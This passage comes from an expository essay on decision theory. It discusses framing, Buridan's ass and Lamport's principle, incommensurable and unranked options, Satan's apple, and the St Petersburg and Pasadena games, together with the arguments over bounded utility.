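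Savage thus gives de Sousa a version of the argument that makes no claims about psychology. A problem needs a frame before anyone can use the rule to solve it, and the rule doesn't provide one. This argument applies to people, companies and any machine that anyone will build. It doesn't obviously apply to an ideal agent, which can use the full grand-world table and so doesn't need to choose which distinctions to drop. Useless distinctions in the table do no harm, because splitting "rain" into "rain on a Tuesday" and "rain on another day" doesn't change any totals if the walker doesn't care about the day.

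It might still matter where the grand world comes from. Seager recalls Fodor's joke about "fridgeons". A particle is a fridgeon if Fodor's refrigerator is switched on, so switching it on makes every particle in the universe a fridgeon. We would never sort the world this way, but logic doesn't forbid it. Odd categories are harmless if an agent only has to add up utilities, but an agent that has to learn from experience needs some view about which patterns are likely to continue, and logic doesn't supply one. Two ideal agents could differ about this, like the two who disagreed about the chance of rain, without either having overlooked anything.

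### Whether to trust what stands out

In *The Rationality of Salience*, a draft paper, Watzl argues that the problem isn't confined to limited agents. An agent with vast information and great speed would still have to determine which reasons to focus on in its situation. Knowing which reasons are relevant to which situations wouldn't help, because the agent would also have to know that this stored knowledge was relevant now. To avoid a regress, the agent must have some way of directing its attention that doesn't depend on first having a justified belief about what is relevant.

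Any agent that has to select what to consider faces the regress, even if its capacity is vast. An agent with unlimited capacity avoids it, because it can take everything into account at once and has nothing to select. Watzl assumes that every agent must restrict the information it uses for each decision, but an ideal agent, as usually defined, has no such limit. One could object that this definition is so far from anything possible that it tells us little about rationality. That may be true, but it is an objection to using ideal agents and doesn't show that their choices are open.

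Watzl argues that if something stands out to agents like us, and we have no reason to distrust this, we are rationally entitled to pay attention to it. Similarly, we can believe that there is a table in front of us without first proving that our vision is reliable, even though illusions occur. Watzl's main argument is that people can't act without relying on salience, so rationality can't require them not to rely on it. Watzl adds that we experience what stands out as a demand from our situation, whose authority we already accept, and that the system behind salience has the function of directing attention to what most needs it. Watzl considers emotions a distraction here, since any mechanism that restricted attention would meet the need.

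The permission covers only attention. Watzl doesn't claim that it is rational to pick the most salient option, or to click on whatever is brightest on the screen. A person can also lose the permission. For example, someone who knew that Iago was steering his attention would have a reason not to follow it.

Even so, the permission lets people with the same preferences and information act differently. Suppose two walkers, both with the utilities in the table, heard on the morning news that half of the rain would come with strong wind. As they leave the house, one notices the trees moving, remembers the wind, and leaves the umbrella. The other notices the dark clouds, thinks only about rain, and takes the umbrella. If Watzl is right, neither was necessarily irrational in what they attended to. Each applied the expected utility rule correctly to the problem as they saw it. An ideal agent with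 the same beliefs and preferences would have remembered the wind and left the umbrella at home.

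## Buridan's ass, and the difference between equal and unranked options

A hungry ass stands exactly halfway between two identical bales of hay. It has no reason to go to one rather than the other, so it stays put and starves. The story is named after Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century French philosopher, but the puzzle is older. Al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, told it about a man and two equally appetising dates, and concluded that anyone who studies choice must admit that there is a power to distinguish between similar things.

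Many later philosophers disliked this conclusion. Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, recounts two views on which a tie is only apparent. Descartes took indifference between two options as a sign that the person lacked some knowledge, and Leibniz thought that perceptions too small to notice always tip the balance.

A tie poses no problem for the expected utility rule. Suppose that eating either bale has a utility of 10 for the ass and starving has a utility of 0. The rule then permits going to either bale and forbids standing still. The ass has an excellent reason to eat one of the bales, and it doesn't need a reason to prefer one bale to the other.

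In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished *choosing* from *picking*. You choose an option when you select it because you prefer it to the alternatives, and you pick one when your preferences between them are symmetrical. Their standard example of picking was the supermarket shelf. Ullmann-Margalit later used a bowl of identical sweets, where you can take only one and would rather have one than none.

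Picking can have a cause, as when a shopper takes the tin of soup that the light happens to fall on. Champagne objects that adding such a cause turns picking into choosing, but this confuses causes with reasons. If the shopper doesn't care about the light, the light explains which tin she took but gives her no reason to take it. If she cares about how far she has to reach, the nearest tin is better for her, so there is no tie.

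### Tossing a coin, and Lamport's argument

Tossing a coin doesn't solve the ass's problem, because the ass would first have to decide whether heads means left or right, and those two arrangements are also equally good. It could toss a second coin to settle the meaning of the first, but the second coin needs a meaning too. An ass that can't act without a preference would therefore never get to the first toss. To give heads a meaning, it must be able to pick between equally good options, in which case it could pick a bale without the coin.

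An ass that chose by fixed habit might still starve, because of a difficulty that has nothing to do with reasons. In *Buridan's Principle*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1984) treats the ass as a physical mechanism. Suppose one bale is at position 0 and the other at position 1, and let A_t(x) be the ass's position after time t if it starts at x. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that A_t(x) is continuous in x, meaning that it has no sudden jumps as the starting position changes. A_t(x) therefore takes every value between 0 and 1, so however large t is, there are starting positions from which the ass is still between the bales at time t. These positions include a whole range, because a small enough shift in the start can't carry the ass all the way to a bale. If t is long enough for the ass to starve, then it starves from those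 positions.

The range of starting positions from which the ass starves can be tiny. Suppose each bale is 1,024 cm from the middle, and the ass's distance from the middle doubles every minute. If it starts 1 cm to the left, it reaches the left bale in ten minutes. If it starts a thousandth of a centimetre to the left, it takes about twenty. Every extra minute before the deadline halves the range, but the range never disappears. With a three-day deadline, its width in centimetres has more than a thousand zeros between the decimal point and the first other digit. This fits Lamport's explanation of why nobody finds asses that have starved between two bales.

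Lamport's general principle is that no device can make a discrete decision within a bounded time if the decision is based on an input with a continuous range of values. The usual response is to add a default, such as going left after an hour of indecision, but Lamport says this "merely pushes the decision back one level". The ass then has to determine whether it is undecided, and from some starting positions it will be only just leaning to the right when the hour is up.

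Random vibrations don't solve the problem either. They make it impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge deliberately, but they are as likely to keep a randomly placed ball from falling as to make it fall. Removing the decision does work. An ass that always walked to the left bale, even when it started beside the right one, would never get stuck. But this is often impractical. A driver at a railway crossing can't always wait for the next train to pass, because it might be an hour away. The driver therefore has to judge whether there is time to cross, and Lamport argues that some arrival times will leave the car on the track when the train comes.

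Computer engineers have met this problem in practice. When a computer checks whether another device has sent it a signal, the signal may be changing. It makes little difference whether the computer responds now or one instruction later, but it has to do one or the other. If 0 volts stands for 0 and 5 volts for 1, the computer may read 2.5 volts, which some of its circuits treat as a 0 and others as a 1. Lamport thinks some early systems probably failed once or twice a week because of this. Engineers now give the circuit a little more time to settle, and the chance that it is still between 0 and 1 falls exponentially with that time.

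The argument depends on continuity, and Lamport acknowledges that no experiment can establish it. He analyses one quantum device that seems to escape the principle and finds that it doesn't, but he has no general proof for quantum mechanics. Even if the principle holds everywhere, it concerns how long a decision takes, not which decisions are rational. If an ass starts slightly to the left, the nearer bale may be its best option, but it may still dither. Any physical machine built to imitate an ideal agent would sometimes decide too late, though engineers could make this extremely rare. The ideal agent itself doesn't have this problem, because philosophers stipulate that it compares exact utilities without delay.

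### Why ties do little harm to the ideal agent

Two ideal agents might go to different bales, like the two who took different tins of soup, and "ideal agent" would still be well defined, because neither cares which bale it gets. The same is true of a tie between very different options, such as a holiday by the sea and one in the mountains, as long as the agent really finds them equally good. Someone else, such as a friend trying to meet the agent there, might care a great deal which one it takes, but the description leaves out nothing that matters to the agent.

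Any improvement to one bale that the ass cares about, however slight, also breaks an exact tie. If the left bale gains a mouthful of hay, and that is enough for the ass to care about, the ass should go left. The condition matters because, as Champagne points out, a trace of extra matter doesn't automatically add utility. In many hard choices, a slight improvement to one option doesn't settle which to choose, even when the chooser cares about the improvement.

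### The small-improvement argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. Suppose the law firm then adds £500 to the salary. The person would prefer the law job with the extra £500 to the same job without it, but may still not prefer the better-paid law job to a career as a clarinettist.

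If the two careers had been equally good, this couldn't happen. Call the original law job A, the better-paid one A+, and the clarinet B.

1. The person doesn't prefer A to B, or B to A.
2. The person prefers A+ to A.
3. The person doesn't prefer A+ to B.
4. If A and B were equally good for the person, anything preferred to A would also be preferred to B, so A+ would be preferred to B.
5. So A and B are not equally good for the person, and they are unranked.

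The fourth step follows from the transitivity axiom. Someone could reject that axiom instead, but then the agent's preferences would be even further from a utility maximiser's.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, states the argument in terms of which options are "better" or "equally good" rather than which are preferred. In one of his examples, a small discount on a trip to Australia doesn't make it better than a trip to South Africa. He finds essentially the same argument in several earlier writers, and the earliest he lists is Ronald de Sousa, in *The Good and the True* (1974). Raz called the possibility of improving one option without making it better than the other "the mark of incommensurability", although he thought that some incommensurable options might lack this mark.

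### Two careers and a range of weights

A small model shows how an agent can have unranked options without any confusion in its thinking. Suppose an agent cares about money and freedom and scores each from 0 upwards. Career A scores 10 for money and 4 for freedom, and career B scores 4 for money and 10 for freedom. If the agent gives money a weight of w, and freedom the rest, the utility of a career is

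w × money + (1 − w) × freedom

An ordinary utility maximiser has a single weight, w. This agent instead treats every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 as acceptable, and prefers one career to another only if the first scores higher at every weight in that range.

| Weight on money | A (10, 4) | A+ (10.5, 4) | B (4, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7.25 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 6.4 |

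B is ahead of A at 0.4 and behind it at 0.6, so the agent prefers neither. A+ is ahead of A in every row, so the agent prefers A+ to A. But B is still ahead of A+ at 0.4, so the raise doesn't settle the choice between the careers.

A is ahead of B at every weight only if its money score is above 13, and behind B at every weight only if its money score is below 8. Between those scores the careers are unranked, and small changes within that range leave them unranked. For an agent with a single weight of 0.5, A and B are equally good only when A's money score is exactly 10.

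The same method works for gambles. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, note that von Neumann and Morgenstern soon recognised that completeness was unrealistic, and describe several theories that represent incomplete preferences by sets of expected utilities. The expected utilities in a set can be based on different probabilities as well as different utilities. Suppose the walker with the umbrella thinks only that the chance of rain is between 40% and 60%. Taking the umbrella scores 5, and leaving it scores anything from 4 to 6. The two acts are unranked, even though the walker knows exactly how good each outcome is.

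An agent with a set of utility functions also needs a decision rule, and there is more than one candidate. Suppose a third career, C, scores 6.8 for both money and freedom, and so has a utility of 6.8 at every weight. Neither A nor B beats C at every weight, so the agent may take C if it may take any option to which it prefers no other. But at every weight either A or B scores at least 7, so a rule that permits only options that are best at some acceptable weight forbids C. If the agent can toss a coin between A and B, and evaluates the toss by its average, both rules forbid C, because the toss scores 7 at every weight and the agent prefers it to C. Without the coin, someone has to specify which rule the agent follows.

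### Incommensurable, on a par, vague or unknown

The model doesn't explain why an agent would have a range of weights. Raz thought that some values have no common measure. On his view, it is false that law is better than the clarinet for this person, false that the clarinet is better, and false that they are equally good, and there is nothing further to discover about how they compare.

The philosopher Ruth Chang agrees that none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equal) holds, but thinks the options may still be comparable. She proposes a fourth relation, *parity*. Saying that Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par as artists compares them, because it implies, for example, that neither is a minor figure next to the other.

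Rabinowicz, building on work by Joshua Gert, defines parity in terms of permitted preferences. One thing is better than another if everyone is required to prefer it, and two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. If Mozart had lived a little longer and written another Requiem and a couple of operas, everyone would have to rank him above the actual Mozart. But one reasonable person may rank both Mozarts above Michelangelo, and another may rank both below.

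On this account, values leave open which artist to prefer, but the preference settles the choice. A person who prefers Michelangelo has a complete ranking of the three artists and knows what to choose. Rabinowicz's account also allows a person to have no settled disposition to choose either way. He says that indifferent people proceed smoothly to a decision, while people with such a gap in their preferences feel conflicted and may choose without resolving the conflict. The agent's own preferences fail to settle what to do only when they have this gap.

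Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, thinks that in most such cases it is indeterminate which option is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether a reddish-orange patch is red. His argument starts by comparing an adventurous career with a row of secure careers that are identical except for their pay, which falls steadily from very high to very low. The best-paid secure careers are better than the adventurous one, and the worst-paid are worse. In between there may be a zone where neither career seems better.

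If Raz is right, it is false throughout this zone that the secure career is better. The zone's upper edge is then either sharp, so that one more penny of pay makes the secure career better, or vague. A sharp edge is hard to believe in, and the model's threshold of 13 looks equally artificial. But Broome argues that the edge can't be vague. At a vague edge, it would be false that the adventurous career is better, and neither true nor false that the secure one is. Broome says this would give the secure career a clear advantage, and any clear advantage makes it better. He calls this the *collapsing principle*, because it collapses the vague edge into a sharp one.

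To support the principle, Broome imagines that you have to name a suburb of Canberra after the greater of two Australians, Wye and Exe. Suppose the claim that Wye is the greater of the two is false, but the same claim about Exe isn't. Exe is then the obvious choice, and Broome infers from this that Exe must be greater. He concludes that the whole zone is vague, so it is never simply false within the zone that the secure career is better. He admits that his view also has an awkward boundary, between careers that are definitely better and those for which this is indeterminate, but he finds it less abrupt.

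Rabinowicz accepts Erik Carlson's counterexample to the collapsing principle. Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect, except that Alf is also a skilled speaker. Suppose it is indeterminate whether skilled speaking makes someone a better philosopher, though it certainly doesn't make anyone a worse one. Then Beth is definitely not better than Alf, but it is indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth. If you had to give a prize to the better philosopher, you should give it to Alf, because he can't be the wrong choice, but it doesn't follow that he is better. The suburb example goes wrong in the same way. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson defends the vagueness view without using the collapsing principle, arguing that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of these cases.

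Broome and Raz could both use the table of careers. For Broome, each weight would be one acceptable way of making "better" precise. At every weight, A is better than B, B is better than A, or they are equal. On a standard theory of vagueness, it follows that one of these three relations holds, although none of them definitely holds. Raz thinks that A is not better than B, B is not better than A, and they are not equal.

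The remaining explanation is ignorance. Chang discusses the objection that very different things are hard to compare, so perhaps we can rationally say only that we are uncertain which is better. For preferences, this means that the agent has an exact weight, say 0.47, but hasn't found out what it is. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes methods of giving advice that use sets to represent this kind of ignorance. The adviser keeps every model of the client's preferences that fits the client's answers so far, and recommends one option over another only if all the models agree. More questions may shrink the set.

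Ignorance is the only one of these explanations that idealisation would certainly remove, since an ideal agent would know its own weights. If it had no exact weights, it would know that too. Ignorance surely explains some hard choices, because people sometimes discover, after a week of thinking or a visit to the office, that they preferred one job all along. But it is a large assumption that there is always an exact fact to discover about how much a person cares for money compared with freedom.

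### Experiments on incomplete preferences

A single choice can't show whether options are equal or unranked, because a person could pick either option in both cases. Researchers therefore look for other signs, such as whether a preference survives a change in how they ask about it. Cailloux and Destercke report a study by Amos Tversky and colleagues about two programmes for a polluted beach. One would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and the other partially for $250,000. When the experimenters asked 104 people to choose, 48% chose the complete clean-up.

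Another 170 people did a matching task, filling in a missing figure to make two programmes equally good. For example, if the missing figure was the cost of the partial clean-up, someone might answer that it would have to be $100,000 to match the complete clean-up at $750,000. That answer implies a preference for the complete clean-up over a partial one that costs $250,000. Only 12% of the answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up.

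Cailloux and Destercke count something as a preference only if it stays the same over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes in presentation. By that definition, the result shows that many people had no preference between the programmes. This conclusion depends heavily on the definition, because someone could have an exact preference and make systematic mistakes in reporting it, perhaps because a direct choice draws attention to the pollution and a missing figure draws attention to the cost.

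Changing answers to repeated questions are another sign of unranked options. In an experiment published in 2017, Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people the same questions about gambles several times in a row, after telling them the questions would repeat. A large majority still gave different answers to the same question at some point. They can't have forgotten their earlier answers or learned anything new. But people might also vary their answers because they are exactly indifferent or like to spread their bets. The small-improvement argument suggests a better test, which is to add a little money to one of the gambles and ask again. People who had been indifferent should now take the improved gamble every time.

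Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer examined whether people would pay a small price to postpone a decision, and proposed treating willingness to pay as a sign that the options were unranked. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, since either option will do. But someone who doesn't know their own preferences might also pay for time to find out, so the test is better at distinguishing unranked options from ties than from unknown preferences.

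Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti tested more directly for gaps in people's preferences by letting participants leave gambles for money unranked. They based payments on preferences estimated from the rankings people did give, so misreporting could reduce participants' earnings. About 40% of participants left something unranked, though they didn't do it often. The rate was similar when people knew the exact chances, which suggests that the gaps came more from unclear tastes than from unclear beliefs. Forcing people to choose made their choices less consistent. Nielsen and Rigotti also looked for gaps that people revealed only indirectly, and found signs of them in up to 98% of participants. The direct measure is more convincing, because inconsistent choices can also be errors. Together, the results make it hard to treat completeness as a harmless assumption about people, though they don't show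 whether an ideal agent would have gaps.

### What could settle an unranked choice

An agent could just pick one, as it does with the bales. This is less comfortable when the options are careers, because the agent gives up something it cares about either way. An agent that picks afresh each time could also exchange A+ for B and later B for A, ending up with a job it likes less than the one it started with. This can't happen with ties if the agent's preferences are transitive.

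Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, works out how an agent might cope with this. In his example, a selfish man called Alpha is about to enter a machine that will change him so much that it will be indeterminate whether Omega, the person who comes out, is him. For $100 now, Alpha can buy Omega an investment worth thousands.

| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is someone else |
|---|---|---|
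| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

Alpha has no obvious way to average the two columns, because he isn't uncertain about a hidden fact and nothing makes either column the right one. If there were instead a 50% chance that Omega was Alpha, investing would score 0 and refusing −40, so Alpha should invest. Williams develops the view that Alpha may invest on some occasions and refuse on others, even when the offers are identical.

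Williams considers two ways to understand such an agent. It may remain undecided about whether Omega is Alpha, but keep track of its past actions so that later ones don't conflict with them. Or it may make up its mind when it has to act by arbitrarily adopting one of the judgements, which he calls *mind-making*. An agent that has made up its mind no longer has a gap on that question, so its later choices fit together without it keeping track of past actions.

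Raz gave a similar role to the will. He thought that reasons usually make several options eligible without ranking them, and that what a person wants then settles which one they take, without having to be a further reason. Chang goes further, arguing that when options are on a par, a person can commit to one of them and thereby create a new reason to choose it. Someone who commits to the clarinet has a reason to be a clarinettist that they didn't have before. One worry is that this makes reasons too easy to create, since a person could commit to something terrible. Chang answers that commitments can create such reasons only when the reasons a person already has don't settle the matter.

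Her account describes what it's like to make a life-changing decision much better than picking does. But an agent's existing reasons don't determine which commitment it makes. If two ideal agents share the weights in the table, one may commit to A and the other to B. Their lives will then differ by six points of money and six points of freedom. Both agents care about these differences, unlike the difference between the bales, so their shared preferences don't make "the ideal agent" well defined here.

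Requiring the agent to use the middle of its range could close the gap, but the result would depend on how the range is described, and the agent's preferences don't favour one description over another. If the range is described by the weight on money, from 0.4 to 0.6, the middle is 0.5. That makes A and B equal, so the smallest raise would settle the choice. If it is described by the ratio of the weight on money to the weight on freedom, it runs from 2/3 to 3/2. The middle of that range gives money a weight of 0.52, and A wins by 7.12 to 6.88. The ratio of freedom to money has the same range, but its middle gives money a weight of 0.48, so B wins by the same margin.

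## Satan's apple and other choices with no best option

An agent can rank every pair of options and still have no best option. The person who could name any whole number and receive that many pounds had this problem, though they might stop caring about more pounds. To rule that out, let the prize be units of utility, which already measure how much the agent cares. The agent has no ties or gaps in its preferences and knows exactly what each act will bring, but the rule to maximise expected utility still forbids every act, because naming a higher number would always bring more utility.

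Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) retells a similar problem that the philosopher John Pollock described in 1983. An immortal owner has a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving for ever, and must decide when to drink it. Suppose that drinking it on day n has a utility of 10 − 5/n and never drinking it has a utility of 0. Drinking it then has a utility of 5 on the first day, 9 on the fifth and 9.9 on the fiftieth. On any day it would be better to wait until tomorrow, but an owner who always waits never drinks the wine and gets a utility of 0.

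### When a best option must exist

With complete and transitive preferences, only an infinite menu can lack a best option. The usual guarantee that an infinite menu has one is the extreme value theorem, which says that a continuous function on a *compact* set reaches a maximum. A set of numbers is compact if it has an upper and a lower limit and includes every point that its members close in on. The numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, form a compact set. If 1 were removed, an agent who wanted the largest number would have no best choice.

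The theorem still holds if continuity is weakened to require only that, when a sequence of options approaches a limit, the option at the limit is at least as good as the sequence leads one to expect. This is enough because a sudden drop in value at the limit is the only kind of discontinuity that can leave no best option.

The number game has no best option because its menu isn't compact. The numbers grow without limit, and there is no infinite number to name. The wine problem has none because utility isn't continuous. The menu includes "never" as the limit of drinking later and later, but utility climbs towards 10 as the agent waits longer and drops to 0 if it never drinks. A compact menu and continuous utility together guarantee a best option, but a menu can have one without them. For example, if the agent in the number game had to pay the amount it named, its best option would be the smallest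 number.

### Satan's apple

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) describes a man in Purgatory who agrees to spend a day in Hell in return for two days in Heaven afterwards. Each time he comes out of Hell, God offers him the same deal and he accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell. His mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. The paper's next puzzle is harder because the person in it doesn't make this mistake.

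Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and numbered them. Eve may take any pieces she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden. Her first priority is to stay, and her second is to eat as much of the apple as she can. Satan asks her to think about piece 1.

1. If she takes only finitely many of the other pieces, adding piece 1 gets her more apple and no penalty.
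2. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will have to leave anyway, so she may as well have piece 1 too.
3. So whatever she does about the others, she does better to take piece 1.
4. The same is true of every other piece, so she should take them all.

She does, and has to leave the Garden.

Suppose first that Eve makes one decision about the whole apple. Steps 1 to 3 are correct, and step 4 would be too if the apple had a finite number of pieces. Arntzenius and colleagues compare this with dressing for a party. If your green trousers go better than your other trousers with everything you own, and you own finitely many clothes, your best outfit includes the green trousers, since you could improve any outfit without them by swapping them in. This argument assumes that there is a best outfit, but Eve has no best set of pieces. She can always improve a finite set by adding a piece,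 and every infinite set is worse than taking nothing. So she doesn't have to take piece 1 just because taking it is better than refusing it.

She need not lose much by having no best option. Suppose staying in the Garden is worth 100 and the whole apple is worth 1, and that piece 1 is half the apple, piece 2 a quarter, and so on. No choice can give her 101, but taking only the first ten pieces gives her about 100.999, whereas taking all of them gives her 1.

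Now suppose Eve decides about one piece at a time, faster and faster, finishing within an hour. If she can bind herself at the start to take the first million pieces and no more, she is again choosing between whole plans. If she can't, the answer depends on how she expects each choice to affect the later ones. She should refuse piece 1 if she thinks taking it would lead her to take all the rest and refusing it would lead her to refuse them. But if she is sure her present choice never influences her later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece. A plan to stop after a million doesn't help, because when she gets to the next piece, taking it will still be better than refusing.

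They defend this by imagining infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each in charge of one piece and wanting only what is best for Eve. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37. In their view, Eve suffers because she can't bind herself, but she isn't irrational, since a person only ever faces particular decisions and she made each one correctly.

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) rejects the idea that a disaster doesn't count against a decision rule if it happens only to agents who can't bind themselves. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* compares Eve's position to having intransitive preferences, because someone could exploit her in much the same way, even though her preferences have no obvious defect.

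The defence is also hard to apply to an ideal agent, which has unlimited willpower and could presumably stick to a plan of eating a million pieces. Whether it should do so depends on what the rule applies to. "A perfect utility maximiser" could mean an agent that applies the rule to whole plans, which keeps the Garden and nearly all the apple, or one that applies it to each act separately, which loses the Garden.

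### The St Petersburg game

An agent that can't find a best number to name might leave the number to chance. It could toss a coin until it lands heads and, if this takes n tosses, name 2ⁿ. The chance of needing exactly n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected utility is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which grows past every finite number. Tossing the coin is therefore better than naming any particular number. But every result is finite. If heads first comes up on the fourth toss, the agent is supposed to name 16, and starting again would be better than that. It could go on tossing for ever without naming anything. Nor is this the best way to use a coin, since naming 2ⁿ + 1 would always bring one unit more.

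This is the St Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli first proposed in 1713 in a more complicated form. In the usual version the prizes are 2ⁿ dollars, and the game seems to be worth any entry fee even though the player has a 75% chance of winning no more than $4. Daniel Bernoulli was answering this puzzle when he argued that extra money matters less to the rich, a point Gabriel Cramer had made ten years earlier. For someone whose utility is the square root of the number of dollars, the game is only as good as a sure $5.83. But Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes bring the problem back. If the prizes are 4ⁿ dollars, their square roots are 2ⁿ, and the expected utility is infinite again.

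An infinite total also stops the rule from making easy comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game, which always pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game. Anyone should prefer it, but both games have infinite expected utility, so the rule treats them as equal.

### The Pasadena game

The sum in the St Petersburg game is clearly infinite, but *Vexing expectations* (Nover and Hájek 2004) describes a game whose sum has no definite value. Someone again tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player gains 2ⁿ/n units of utility if the number of tosses, n, is odd, and loses that amount if n is even.

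| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| Payoff | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 | 32/5 |
| Probability × payoff | 1 | −1/2 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1/5 |

Adding up the bottom row from left to right gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − … = ln 2, or about 0.69.

Now take the same terms in a different order, with two negative terms after each positive one:

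1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Combining each positive term with the negative term after it gives 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is the original series with every term halved. So the total is now about 0.35.

Putting the terms in other orders can produce any total. The positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms alone add up to minus infinity. To reach 100, you can add positive terms until the total passes 100, then negative terms until it falls below 100, and keep alternating. The terms shrink towards zero, so the total overshoots by less and less and settles at 100.

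Nover and Hájek argue against using the order of the tosses, though it might seem natural. They imagine writing the payoffs on cards, dropping the cards and picking them up in a different order. This doesn't change the game, and expected utility is supposed to depend only on the probabilities and payoffs.

The Altadena game pays one unit more than the Pasadena game whatever happens, so it is obviously better, but the rule doesn't give that answer either. *Strong and weak expectations* (Easwaran 2008) reports Terrence Fine's proof that the Pasadena game can be assigned any value without violating a standard set of axioms. Two ideal agents with the same utilities and the same beliefs about the coin could therefore disagree so much that one would pay 100 units to play the game and the other would pay 100 units to avoid it.

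### Limiting how good things can get

The prizes in these games must grow without limit, and so must the losses in the Pasadena game. If an agent's utility is bounded above and below, every gamble has a finite expected utility. Savage's axioms require utility to be bounded in this way. Wakker (1993) recounts in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* that Peter Fishburn and Savage discovered this only after Savage had proposed the axioms.

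The conflict is easiest to see with the continuity axiom, extended to gambles with infinitely many prizes. An agent with unlimited utility prefers one unit to nothing, and the St Petersburg game to one unit. By continuity, some chance of playing the game, with nothing otherwise, must be as good as one unit. But no such chance exists, because any chance above zero is worth more than every finite amount, and a chance of zero is worth nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem avoids this problem if each lottery has only finitely many prizes.

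Wakker attributes the bound on utility to a different axiom, completeness, which in Savage's theory requires agents to rank even acts with infinite or undefined expected utility. He shows that relaxing completeness alone allows unbounded utility. So anyone who already doubts that an agent must rank everything has little reason to accept bounded utility on the basis of Savage's axioms.

There are other arguments for and against a ceiling on utility. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, object that an agent without a ceiling would give up a long and happy life for a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of something good enough, even if it would otherwise lose everything it values. Arntzenius and colleagues reply with the example of Methuselah, who would trade a sure dollar for even a tiny chance of a longer life, if the extension were long enough. His preferences seem coherent,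 and they require unbounded utility. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, distrust intuitions about such huge numbers. They cite an experiment in which people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000.

Their own argument concerns Lin, who values money in proportion to its amount and holds a ticket for a St Petersburg game. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate St Petersburg game, plus $100. Lin spends $50 travelling to make the swap, but when she arrives she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket, still undecided, is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it. She would have done this whatever the other ticket had won, so she could have known in advance that she would spend the $50 for nothing.

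Russell and Isaacs argue that to avoid such losses, an agent must not have an endless series of options, each at least twice as good as the last. This requirement is weaker than a ceiling on finite utilities. For example, it allows someone whose only outcomes are staying at home, going to the park and going to the aquarium to consistently find the aquarium infinitely better than the park. Arntzenius and colleagues would presumably say that Lin, like Eve, made each choice correctly and lacked only the ability to bind herself.

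In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) thinks it premature to limit what agents may value because of a technical problem with sums. Ord uses the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals an infinite number ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω, so two gambles with infinite expected utility needn't be equally good. Some sums still have no definite value. For example, 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is either ω/2 + 1/2 or −ω/2, depending on an arbitrary choice in constructing the numbers, and Ord treats it as indeterminate whether this sum is above zero. The approach therefore wouldn't tell an agent whether to choose a gamble with that expected utility over nothing.

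Russell and Isaacs have a more general objection to such systems. Suppose that the St Petersburg game has some infinite value and that a sure prize has the same value. The prize is better than anything the game can pay, so the agent should prefer it to the game, which means the two can't be equally good. The objection is weaker if the new numbers only rank gambles and no sure prize is infinitely good. *Decision theory unbound* (2024) also defends unbounded utility, arguing that in ethics it is compatible with a desirable decision theory.

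Even if a ceiling on utility is justified, it doesn't guarantee a best option. For example, the utility of drinking the wine has a ceiling of 10, but there is still no best day to drink it.

### Differences and long runs

Colyvan proposes subtracting one act's utility from the other's in each state and averaging the differences, weighted by probability. The Altadena game pays 1 more than the Pasadena game in every state, so its advantage is 1. The method still works if the Altadena game instead pays one unit less than the Pasadena game when heads first comes up on the 100th toss, which reduces its advantage to 1 − 1/2⁹⁹.

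But the proposal can compare two games only when the differences between their utilities have a definite average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample from Martin Peterson. Two games are alike except that one adds a free St Petersburg game if heads first comes up on the second toss, and the other adds it if heads first comes up on the third. The first game is better because the bonus is twice as likely, but the calculation comes to infinity minus infinity. The method also doesn't show whether to play the Pasadena game at all. Not playing has a utility of 0 in every state, and subtracting 0 leaves the game's original series, which has no definite average.

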